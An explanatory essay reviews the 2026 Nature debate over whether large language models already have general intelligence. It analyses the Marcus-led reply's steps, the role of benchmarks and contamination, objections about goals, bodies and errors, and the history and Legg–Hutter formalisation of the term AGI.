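# Benchmark scores and real-world flexibility in the February 2026 Marcus response on AGI

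## The Nature essay and the response to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that is general in the way a person's is, unlike that of a program that only plays chess or only translates. Researchers disagree about what else the term requires. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind complain that the field has no clear framework for measuring this progress, and that the ambiguity "fuels subjective claims". In February 2026, the journal Nature published two opposing views. Four academics argued that current AI systems already have general intelligence. Three others replied in the same volume that such claims confuse test performance with intelligence itself.

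The systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers tune those numbers on a large body of writing until the network predicts text well, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A user can describe a new task in ordinary words, or show a few worked examples, and the model will attempt it without further training. This ability, which chess programs lack, is the main reason the question of generality arises.

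Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule. They treat the score as a sign of some wider ability, which can be a mistake. Developers can game a benchmark by raising the score without a matching rise in that ability. A benchmark can also be contaminated, meaning that its questions, or close copies of them, appear in the model's training data, so the model may have memorized the answers. Burnell and colleagues note that many of the better benchmarks are fully public and therefore open to contamination, and they want private test sets instead.

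*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. The essay appeared in Nature, volume 650, pages 36 to 40. Alfredo Vannacci, who later wrote to Nature against it, gives its date as 2 February in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*. It was a Comment, an opinion piece, which Nature had invited, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. She reports that all four authors hold posts at the university. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science. Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works across data science, philosophy and policy. They had debated the question among themselves for a year. They judge general intelligence by breadth and depth of ability, with humans as the standard of comparison.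 Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

The reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), was much shorter. It appeared on page 792 of the same volume as a Correspondence, Nature's format for letters. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote it. Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome who studies how information spreads online. Capraro studies human behaviour at the University of Milan-Bicocca. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticised claims about language models for years. The three also released a preprint with the same title, and Marcus posted a longer version of the letter on his own site. That version was public by 18 February, when the blog New Savanna quoted it in *AGI has NOT been achieved*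 (2026). The longer version contains the phrase "writing in this journal", which suggests that the three first drafted it for Nature and then cut it down.

### The steps of the response

The longer version, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is continuous prose with evidence and definitions scattered through it. Its argument has six steps when put in order.

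1. **AGI meant flexible competence under novelty.** The people who introduced the term wanted systems that cope with many environments and carry their competence over to tasks they have not met before. Some later writers weakened it, by equating AGI with broad benchmark performance or with the ability to do a large share of paid work.
2. **Claims that AGI has arrived rest on benchmarks.** The three authors say this of "much of the argument", and their example from the essay is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation.
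3. **Benchmark success does not entail flexibility.** Benchmarks isolate narrow skills and strip away context. Developers also train on the tests themselves, or on synthetic data that closely resembles them.
4. **Like behaviour can come from unlike processes.** Pigeons have learned to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, including pictures new to them, and the authors do not think this shows abstract or flexible reasoning. They say the same caution applies to an LLM whose answers match a person's.
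5. **Real-world evidence shows a shortfall.** Here the authors bring in studies of automation at work, an estimate of small gains in productivity, and tests of medical models that became unstable when conditions shifted slightly. They add that LLMs lack lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set up and correct their work.
6. **So AGI has not been reached.**

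These steps are open to different kinds of objection. Step 1 is partly history and partly a decision about which meaning people should follow now. Step 2 describes an opponent's reasoning, so anyone can check it against the essay. Steps 3 and 4 are general points about evidence that would hold for a model built in 2030 as well as one built in 2025. The authors support step 5 with studies from 2023 to 2025, and a newer system could make that step false without affecting the rest of the argument.

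### Not shown, or absent

"AGI has not been reached" can mean either that nobody has shown AGI to exist or that today's systems lack it. Showing that a test for AGI is faulty removes evidence that AGI exists, but does not establish that today's systems lack it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude both that AGI has not been shown and that it is absent, without marking the move from one to the other. For the first, they write that benchmark performance, "even across many tasks, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence". For the second, they write that current systems "do not exhibit the flexible, self-directed competence" that the original concept stood for. Capraro's summary of the argument on social media, which the blog New Savanna reproduces, covers steps 1, 3 and 4: the definition has shifted, benchmark performance is different from handling novelty, and the same output can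 come from different processes. These points do not show that AGI is absent, although the blog's headline says it is.

To conclude that AGI has not been shown, the authors need steps 1, 2 and 3. Step 2 matters because a case for AGI that rests on other evidence would survive any attack on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues claim to rely on more than benchmarks. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that we judge other people's intelligence from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" and should judge machines the same way. The response to that wider evidence depends on step 4, which extends the doubt from test scores to all kinds of behaviour.

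There is also a gap between "does not entail" and "is not good evidence". Chen and colleagues can happily accept step 3 in its strict form, since by their own account, again as Daily Nous quotes it, "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates." And Quattrociocchi and colleagues allow that general intelligence "would presumably entail strong benchmark performance". Once they allow this, strong performance has to count for something. Let G stand for "the system has general intelligence" and B for "it does well across many benchmarks". If G guarantees B, Bayes' rule gives

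P(G | B) = P(G) / [P(G) + P(B | not G) × (1 − P(G))]

For anyone who starts out undecided, the result is higher than P(G) as long as a system without general intelligence had some chance of doing badly. The size of the increase depends on P(B | not G), the chance that such a system would score just as well. To use invented numbers, suppose someone starts at 20%. If one in ten systems without general intelligence could produce the scores, that person should move to about 71%. If nine in ten could, the person should move only to about 22%. Gaming and contamination raise P(B | not G). Step 3 therefore depends on how common and how large these effects are in the tests the essay relies on, which the point about entailment does not settle.

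The claim that AGI is absent needs only steps 1 and 5. Someone who thought benchmarks were excellent could still conclude that AGI is absent if the systems kept failing at things that general intelligence requires. It is also consistent to distrust successful behaviour under step 4 while counting failures under step 5, because failing at a requirement is more informative than passing one test of it.

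According to Johnson, the Nature essay points out that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and that nobody denies them general intelligence on that ground. Step 5 therefore has to identify failures that would count against a person too, or else explain why machines should meet a higher standard. In support of this step, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies for the economic and medical points, but they give no source for their claims that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning and need extensive human help.

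The two sides hardly disagree about the facts on goals. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, quotes the essay's admission that present-day LLMs "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted". Its authors think this does not matter, and compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. In the longer version of the response, the authors leave "autonomous goal-directed behavior" out of their opening definition but apply it near the end as one of three original standards. If autonomy is part of the definition of AGI, as it is in some older definitions, then the absence of AGI in early 2026 follows almost directly from a fact both sides accept. Otherwise, the claim of absence has to rest on the evidence about flexibility and reliability, which is much more open to dispute.

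Two other critics of the essay are clearer about which conclusion they are drawing. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter that Nature printed in April, argues only that AGI has not been shown. Vannacci says we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas the known mechanism of text prediction already explains what an LLM does. The letter expressly leaves open the possibility of AGI. Edward Feser, a writer on philosophy, draws both conclusions in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) and distinguishes them. Feser first argues that the essay proves nothing, because its definition of intelligence is too loose to exclude mere mimicry, and then adds that we already know AI has no intelligence. Feser holds that computers by design only simulate intelligence, as stage magicians only simulate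 magic, so no performance could change the answer. That position does not need step 5. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a riskier claim than either critic, because theirs is about current systems and evidence can overturn it.

### The same dispute in 2023

Marcus had been through much of this debate before. In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, declared in Noema magazine that AGI had arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* based its case on the ability of LLMs to take up tasks that their designers never envisioned. Older systems did one job or a fixed list of jobs, while the new ones could work from a description or a handful of examples, and the two men considered this the threshold that mattered. They admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes.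 They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that people now recognise as the first general-purpose machine of its kind, even though later computers are far faster and more reliable.

Marcus answered within about a week, together with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), they accused the Noema authors of lowering the bar. They argued that LLMs hardly met the classical criteria, which Marcus had drawn up after consulting two of the people behind the term, and that reliability was the weakest point. Models of the time, they noted, made mistakes in counting, multiplying five-digit numbers and following the rules of chess. They also objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams GPT-4 had been trained on, which made its exam results hard to interpret. Like the 2026 response, the article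 drew two conclusions without separating them: that there was "zero justification" for saying that current technology had achieved general intelligence, and outright that general intelligence had not yet been achieved.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 were already in place in 2023. The later response mainly adds step 4, where it draws on experiments by Quattrociocchi's own research group. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already partly accepted both lines of criticism. They agreed that a model that passes a law exam is not necessarily fit to practise law, because its training may be tuned to the exact kinds of question on the exam. But they rejected any demand that an intelligent system be built in a particular way. They argued that if a test can be passed without intelligence, the remedy is a better test, which is still the most direct answer to step 4.

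The list of failures has aged worst. A little over two years after the complaint about five-digit multiplication, Johnson's summary of the essay lists gold-medal performance at olympiads among the things leading LLMs can already do. The dispute over the word "AGI" has progressed much less. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

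## How the essay decides that a system has general intelligence

Unlike Huang and Brockman, Chen and colleagues define general intelligence. They start from what they call a common informal definition, that a system with general intelligence can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In a passage that Feser quotes on his blog, they add that general intelligence is having "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth is ability in several domains (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks), and depth is strong performance within them.

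Neither measure is new. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cites two older writers who separated narrow from general ability similarly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil defined narrow AI by the "particular functions" it performs, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that bats beat people at interpreting sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind graded AI systems on depth and breadth together. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), LLMs counted as "Emerging" AGI on that scale, and no system then in use had reached the next level, "Competent". Models have improved a great deal since, so the two verdicts need not conflict. Judging whether a system has general intelligence also requires deciding how much breadth and depth is enough.

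Chen and colleagues decide whether a system has general intelligence by pointing to clear cases. They think that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous), but that we can recognise obvious examples without one. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it calculates better than any person. They also use imaginary cases, such as aliens and oracles, to work out which features matter.

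The argument depends on the imaginary cases more than it seems to. A person has more breadth than a calculator, but a person is also alive, has a body, grew up among other people and chooses what to do. A test based on any of these differences would also count the person as generally intelligent and the calculator as not, so the real examples cannot show that breadth and depth are what counts. An alien that talks to us only by radio is meant to show that general intelligence doesn't require a body, and an oracle that only answers questions is meant to show that it doesn't require goals. Much of the best criticism is about whether these two cases show that.

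Besides objecting that the definition fails to exclude mimicry, Feser argues that it is circular, because a "cognitive" task is usually understood as one that requires intelligence. He also argues that it lists the by-products of intelligence but omits its essence, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, mathematics and science follow from that capacity.

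The charge of circularity is the weaker of these, since explaining a word by examples does not require a prior definition. People could pick out gold long before anyone knew its chemistry. But gold is Feser's own example, and it also supports his argument. Pyrite is yellow and metallic too, and a miner who has only compared gold with coal cannot tell whether colour or composition matters. Chen and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, while Feser judges it by what produces the performance, so a longer list of things that LLMs can do would not persuade him.

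### What general intelligence does not require

The authors reject four common requirements:

- **Perfection.** Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality.
- **Universal mastery.** Nobody can do every cognitive task. Other species also have abilities that people lack, such as the octopus's independent control of eight arms.
- **Human-like workings.** The authors call intelligence "a functional property", meaning that it depends on what a system can do and could exist in a brain or in a computer.
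- **Superintelligence.** A system can have general intelligence without exceeding human abilities.

The same argument rules out all of these demands except human-like workings. People have general intelligence, so a test that nearly everyone fails cannot be a test for it. This is a good argument, and it answers some popular objections, such as the objection that no LLM has matched Einstein. Johnson reports that the authors trace some of the inflated demands to industry, where leaders set standards by profitability. A company may well want perfect reliability or instant learning from a product, but we don't require either before calling a person intelligent.

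The argument cannot refute the demand for human-like workings, because every human being would meet it. Chen and colleagues therefore need the example of the alien, whose workings could be nothing like ours. Feser accepts that intelligence "need not always look exactly the way it does in us", but asks how far it may depart from the human case. If someone claimed that a stone was intelligent, he says, it would not help to add that intelligent things need not resemble humans. Chen and colleagues can answer that a stone cannot do mathematics or hold a conversation, but they have less to say about a system that does both in a very different way from humans.

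A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, objects that the authors set the bar low when it suits them. They don't require an LLM to match both number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, because no one person does both. But an LLM has more memory and computing power than any person, and the commenter would expect a human with the same resources to do at least as well. The commenter suggests comparing machines and people given equal energy and space, and likens doing otherwise to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

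That comparison would measure efficiency, which the authors are entitled to treat as a possible product of general intelligence and not as part of it. But the commenter is right that breadth is weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. Someone who can discuss law, chemistry and Portuguese grammar has probably had to understand a good deal, because people can't remember enough to do it from memory alone. An LLM may be able to rely more on memorized material, since its training data covers all three subjects.

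The approach assumes that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues mention the view that nobody has it, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. One prominent supporter of that view, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, has called general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed and distinguished general from universal intelligence, much as the essay does. Chen told Johnson that LLMs have general intelligence "insofar as" individual humans do. If LeCun is right, neither has it, but Chen and colleagues could still argue that the two are on a par.

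### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues arrange their evidence in three tiers, each more demanding than the last, which Johnson describes as follows.

| Tier | What counts | Had LLMs met it by early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
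| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | The authors do not claim this |

For the Turing test, Johnson points to a 2025 experiment at the authors' university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. For the expert level, the authors also mention theorems that LLMs helped leading mathematicians prove, and scientific hypotheses from LLMs that experiments later confirmed. They do not require the superhuman level, because hardly any human reaches it.

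The authors add that this is already more than we ask of each other, since we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That is true, but we have a reason. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a short conversation with a stranger tells us something about abilities that never came up. Psychologists' definition of general intelligence grew out of this finding, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the debate about AI has largely ignored that definition. Whether one ability predicts another to the same degree in LLMs is a separate empirical question. Until someone answers it, the same conversation is weaker evidence about an LLM than about a stranger, and it is fair to require more evidence for the LLM.

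### From performance to intelligence

Chen and colleagues use inference to the best explanation to argue that these achievements show intelligence. This means comparing the possible explanations of a fact and accepting the one that accounts for it best. Suppose a new coworker gets a joke, repairs a spreadsheet and explains a tax rule. Luck or memorised lines could in principle produce all three, but general intelligence explains them better, and we can conclude this without examining the coworker's brain. Chen and colleagues call this "the same reasoning we use in attributing general intelligence to other people" and apply it to LLMs.

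The main rival explanation is that an LLM is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training data without understanding them. As Johnson describes the critics' view, such a system must fail on truly new problems. If that is right, every such problem that an LLM solves is evidence against this explanation, and the authors believe that this evidence has been growing.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, accepts inference to the best explanation but argues that the authors have misapplied it, because it has to take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. In a grocery store, Maudlin can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If he knew that many people had spent a lot of time making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. We know that engineers built LLMs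 and that other people have brains like our own, so in his view treating the two differently is not a bias. Maudlin would sooner attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien than to an LLM, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

Maudlin is right about the method, and his point counts against the demand to judge machines and people in the same way. Knowing that developers trained a system on human writing raises the chance that it would perform well without general intelligence, which is P(B | not G) in Bayes' rule, but does not show by how much. A shopper who suspects that a piece of fruit is fake can run a harder test by biting into it. Maudlin, however, would not accept any test of output alone. He gives the example of an enormous look-up table that stores a reply to every possible input. Vannacci reaches a similar position from the known mechanism of text prediction. For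 both, the dispute is about the process that produces the answers.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes the related complaint that the industry has turned the outward signs of thought into a design brief for LLMs, and that it is circular to build and evaluate a system by the same tests. "Circular" is too strong, because training for a test can still teach the skill, as it does at a driving school. But a test is weaker evidence when developers aim at it directly, and chatbot developers aim most at the conversational signs in the essay's lowest tier. Salvaggio also asks how anyone could observe that an LLM has gone beyond "superficial engagement", which the definition of depth requires. This is possible in some domains, since a program runs or it doesn't, as Salvaggio grants, and other mathematicians can check a proof. But somebody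 has to judge whether practical reasoning or creative work is "competent", and the essay gives no method for doing so.

### Whether the case rests on benchmarks

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are partly right that the essay relies on benchmarks. The essay's claim to depth comes from its expert tier, and much of that tier consists of Olympiad papers and sets of PhD-level questions. These are fixed tasks with scoring rules, so the worries about gaming and contamination apply to them directly.

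The Turing test, the response's example, fits the description less well. It has a scoring rule, but the judges make up their own questions, so there is no answer key to leak into the training data. Its weakness is that judges can be gullible. New theorems and confirmed hypotheses are not benchmark results, since nobody had the answers beforehand. Criticism of benchmarks therefore doesn't apply to them, and the response has to address them differently, by considering how much of the work was new and how much of it the model did.

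Feser thinks that the whole cascade of evidence "boils down to nothing more than a stale appeal to the Turing test". He is right that all of the evidence is about behaviour. But a system passes the Turing test by convincing a judge, whereas the validity of a proof doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of its source. Someone who treats the two as the same kind of evidence is ignoring how good the performance is.

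A more serious gap in the essay's standard is that its five domains are all subject areas. A system could be strong in every one of them and still go wrong when a familiar problem arrives in an unfamiliar form, or when the aim changes halfway through. Chen told Johnson that the real question is whether LLMs show "the flexible, general competence characteristic of human thought", so he and the response's authors agree that flexibility matters. But neither breadth nor depth, as the essay defines them, measures it directly. Breadth is weaker evidence of flexibility in a system with training data on every subject than in a person, who has to apply a limited education to new subjects. *What General Intelligence Requires* similarly concludes that rising benchmark scores do not show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available tests do not cover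 all of them.

### Goals and the Oracle of Delphi

The authors concede that even coding agents, which are LLMs that write and repair software with little supervision, typically start work only when a user gives them a task. They use a comparison with the Oracle of Delphi to argue that a system without goals of its own can still be intelligent. They also warn against treating intelligence and autonomy as the same thing just because people have both. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence.

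*By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, a mostly sympathetic blog post, calls autonomy "probably the strongest remaining objection". Will Conner, at Daily Nous, supports the objection by arguing it is plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations, and pursue them adaptively. The warning against conflating intelligence with autonomy does not answer this argument. It explains how someone could falsely believe that intelligence needs autonomy, but the authors still have to show that the belief is false.

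A commenter at Leiter Reports develops the objection further, arguing that a response counts as intelligent only in relation to a goal it serves. In a new, open-ended situation nobody has set the goal, so a system that copes with it has to work out for itself what is worth doing. If a user always does this for the system, the generality belongs to the user. The commenter adds that the Oracle is a bad example, because the Greeks believed a god stood behind it and chose to stay silent until asked.

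Another participant in the same discussion replied that the lack of goals is "probably more like a product choice" than a limit of the technology. Companies want predictable models, and a model that developed its own goals would be a safety risk. Researchers have experimented with agents that generate their own goals. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also appear to set subgoals and return to them after a dead end.

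The objection combines two demands. The first is that the system should originate its own purposes, and here the authors have the stronger argument. A translator who works all day on texts that other people choose is no less intelligent for that, whatever the Greeks believed about Delphi. The second demand is that the system should manage goals well once it has a task, by breaking the task down, noticing when the plan has stopped making sense, and changing it. A translator who carried on with page 40 after learning that the client had sent the wrong book would lack an ability that general intelligence plausibly includes. The Oracle comparison has no bearing on this ability, because an oracle never has a task that lasts longer than one answer. Conner's objection therefore stands in this narrower form, and whether LLMs meet the demand depends on evidence about how they handle long and changing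 tasks. Conner also claims that, if the requirement is right, LLMs could never meet it even in principle. The work on subgoals and on agents that generate goals makes that claim much harder to accept.

### Bodies

Some critics hold that general intelligence requires a body. The authors call this an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would regard an alien who communicated by radio, or a brain kept alive in a vat, as intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.

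Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noticed that the standard shifts here. The authors first characterised AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but then they accuse critics of bias for holding machines to a human standard. Controlling a body is arguably one of our core cognitive abilities. Story says the alien on the radio might be intelligent but would not have AGI as the authors first characterised it.

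The authors could answer that "almost all" leaves room for an exception, or that they had moved on to breadth and depth, where their list of domains doesn't include movement. Either answer would make them consistent, but it would also show that their argument depends heavily on the list. They give no independent reason for including practical reasoning but not finding one's way around an unfamiliar kitchen. A system can show a good deal of ability through text in all five domains they name.

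Conner criticizes the examples. Hawking was a living man with plans of his own, so he is a poor model for a brain in a vat. The alien shows at most that something without a visible body can be intelligent, but the authors need it to be *generally* intelligent. As Conner understands it, people usually think bodies matter because a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which has nothing to do with human anatomy.

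Even so, the authors' conclusion that general intelligence does not require motor skills seems right. Conner's reason supports a need for feedback, but a system can get feedback without limbs. A coding agent responds to feedback when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries a different fix. The Hawking example leaves open whether a mind could *acquire* general intelligence without ever having had a body, since Hawking had the use of his for many years. If LLMs turned out to lack an ability that people pick up by handling things, that gap in their breadth would count against them under the essay's own standard.

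### Errors and slow learning

LLMs sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. The authors compare this to human false memories, and write that it is becoming less common in current models and does not "in any case" rule out general intelligence. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher, objects at Daily Nous that the comparison uses one word for two different things, a person misremembering and an LLM picking the wrong statistical associate, and that an LLM can therefore make mistakes no person would. Another commenter there points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, and claims that an LLM's errors are "completely unpredictable". David Duffy replies to Freschi that many of these failings resemble neurological deficits, such as the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome, and that people with such deficits can still be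 generally intelligent.

The essay is right that confident error does not by itself disqualify a system, because an odd kind of mistake is no more disqualifying than an odd kind of mechanism. Errors still matter, since depth means strong performance, and a system that invented half its answers would not have it. Above some rate, hallucination therefore counts against general intelligence, and that rate must be lower for errors that give no warning, since nobody can work around them. The essay does not specify the rate. The commenter's phrase "completely unpredictable" is also a claim about measurement, but the commenter provides no measurements to support it.

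One objection is that LLMs learn slowly, because they need vast amounts of text while children pick up a concept from a few examples. The authors reply that this comparison ignores "billions of years of evolutionary 'pre-training'", which gave children useful expectations about the world before they had learned anything. They add that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year.

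Freschi thinks the disparity in data is too large for the way babies learn to be compared with the way LLMs do. In her view, the easiest explanation is that a baby recognises a pattern, whereas an LLM relies on sheer quantity. Duffy agrees that children learn from much less data but doubts that this makes the two processes incomparable. He seems right on this narrow point, because a difference in the amount of data does not by itself show that the processes differ in kind.

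The chess example is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that two players can have equal skill after unequal training. If a friend mastered chess in one year, Go in the next and Russian in a third, most people would take that speed as a sign of intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet based an argument on this distinction between skill and speed of learning in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarises his argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data and without any general ability to reason. Anyone who accepts Chollet's view will think that the chess example assumes what it was meant to prove. The point about evolution is stronger, since it gives a reason not to compare a newborn with an untrained network. It also suggests a fairer comparison, between an adult and a trained model that both face something new. How quickly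 the model learns in that situation has to be tested by experiment, not inferred from the amount of text in its original training.

### One ability or a bundle

The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the problem lies more in the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence than in the answer. In *Turing cycles*, Magnus describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", which people are tempted to treat as one thing because they are related. The history of intelligence testing in the twentieth century shows how strong that temptation is. AI may therefore have human-level intelligence in one sense and lack it in another. Magnus also objects to switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Chen and colleagues carefully separate general intelligence from superintelligence, but many people use "AGI" for both, and the term makes people think of science-fiction robots.

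Other researchers with similar doubts propose asking whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, rather than treating progress in AI as a single ladder towards human level. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* summarises their article in Science.

Chen and colleagues could accept much of this. They deny that there is a sharp threshold, and they let evidence accumulate across many abilities, which is how one would treat a bundle. But they cannot easily keep the confidence of their title, "The evidence is clear". If a system is far above most people at olympiad mathematics and below them at something else in the bundle, the verdict depends on how much weight each ability gets. The clear cases don't help decide this, because a person has nearly all the abilities and a calculator has one. An LLM falls between them, with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses unlike either.

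As of early December 2026, the four authors do not appear to have published a formal reply to Marcus and his co-authors, to Vannacci or to the philosophers. Chen has lectured on the subject for an adult education programme at the university. The lecture's undated description, Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, restates the evidence from the Turing test, mathematics competitions and PhD-level problems, and attributes many experts' resistance to causes that are "part conceptual, part emotional, and part commercial". It does not address the objections about adaptive goals or the shifting definition.

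## What AGI meant when the term was introduced

The first step of the response is partly a historical claim, which can be checked against old documents. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that the term AGI originally stood for "robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks". They cite a 2007 definition of machine intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter and a 2014 overview by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They say this meaning stayed "broadly stable for many years", until other writers weakened it. But the term is ten years older than the 2007 work, and the first person known to have used it was thinking about work and war.

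### From Gubrud to Goertzel

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He defined AGI as AI at least as complex and fast as the human brain. It also had to be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and to do the work of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

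Gubrud's test is whether the machine can replace people. It need not be conscious or have any other competence irrelevant to the job. This is a problem for the response, which treats definitions based on human work as a later departure. Gubrud's definition also requires flexibility, though mostly by implication, because a machine that can replace a person anywhere in a factory or an army will have to cope with surprises.

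Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". He emailed friends for a less controversial title, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned only some years later that Gubrud's paper had already used the term.

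Goertzel and Pennachin, who put "AGI" into circulation, had two reasons for avoiding the existing term "strong AI". It implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed insulting to people who had built systems such as a chess champion. The philosopher John Searle had also given it a technical meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. They preferred "AGI" partly because it left that question out. They also liked that it echoed psychology's "general intelligence". Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural".

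The response cites Goertzel's 2014 overview for an emphasis on open-ended learning over performance on predefined tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), the Google DeepMind paper that grades systems by depth and breadth, cites the same overview and a 2008 work by Legg as examples of defining AGI by human-level performance on cognitive tasks. Both descriptions could be fair, because people manage most cognitive tasks by learning how to do them. But the DeepMind paper's description is very close to the informal definition that Chen and colleagues start from, so they did not need to weaken the term to reach it.

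### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the response better support. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then expressed mathematically.

An agent, in their framework, is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. A game of chess fits this description, and so does a game of guessing how coins will land. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1. The agent's intelligence, written Υ, is then

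Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Weighting by simplicity rewards an agent, on average, for guessing the simpler pattern.

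Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist performs perfectly in the simplest one and fails in the other two, while a generalist performs fairly well in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.525** |

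The generalist scores higher, even though the specialist is perfect in the environment with the most weight. A specialist in the third environment would have scored only 0.125. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue can only play chess, which carries little weight because it is a fairly complex environment. They rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and acts at random a tenth of the time.

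The generalist does not always score higher, however. If its reward fell to 0.55 in each environment, its total would be 0.481, less than the specialist's. With equal weights, the generalist would still score well above the specialist, with an average of 0.55 to 0.33. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of weights, which is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter admit that program lengths depend on which idealised computer runs the programs, and that choosing a different computer can change how two agents compare.

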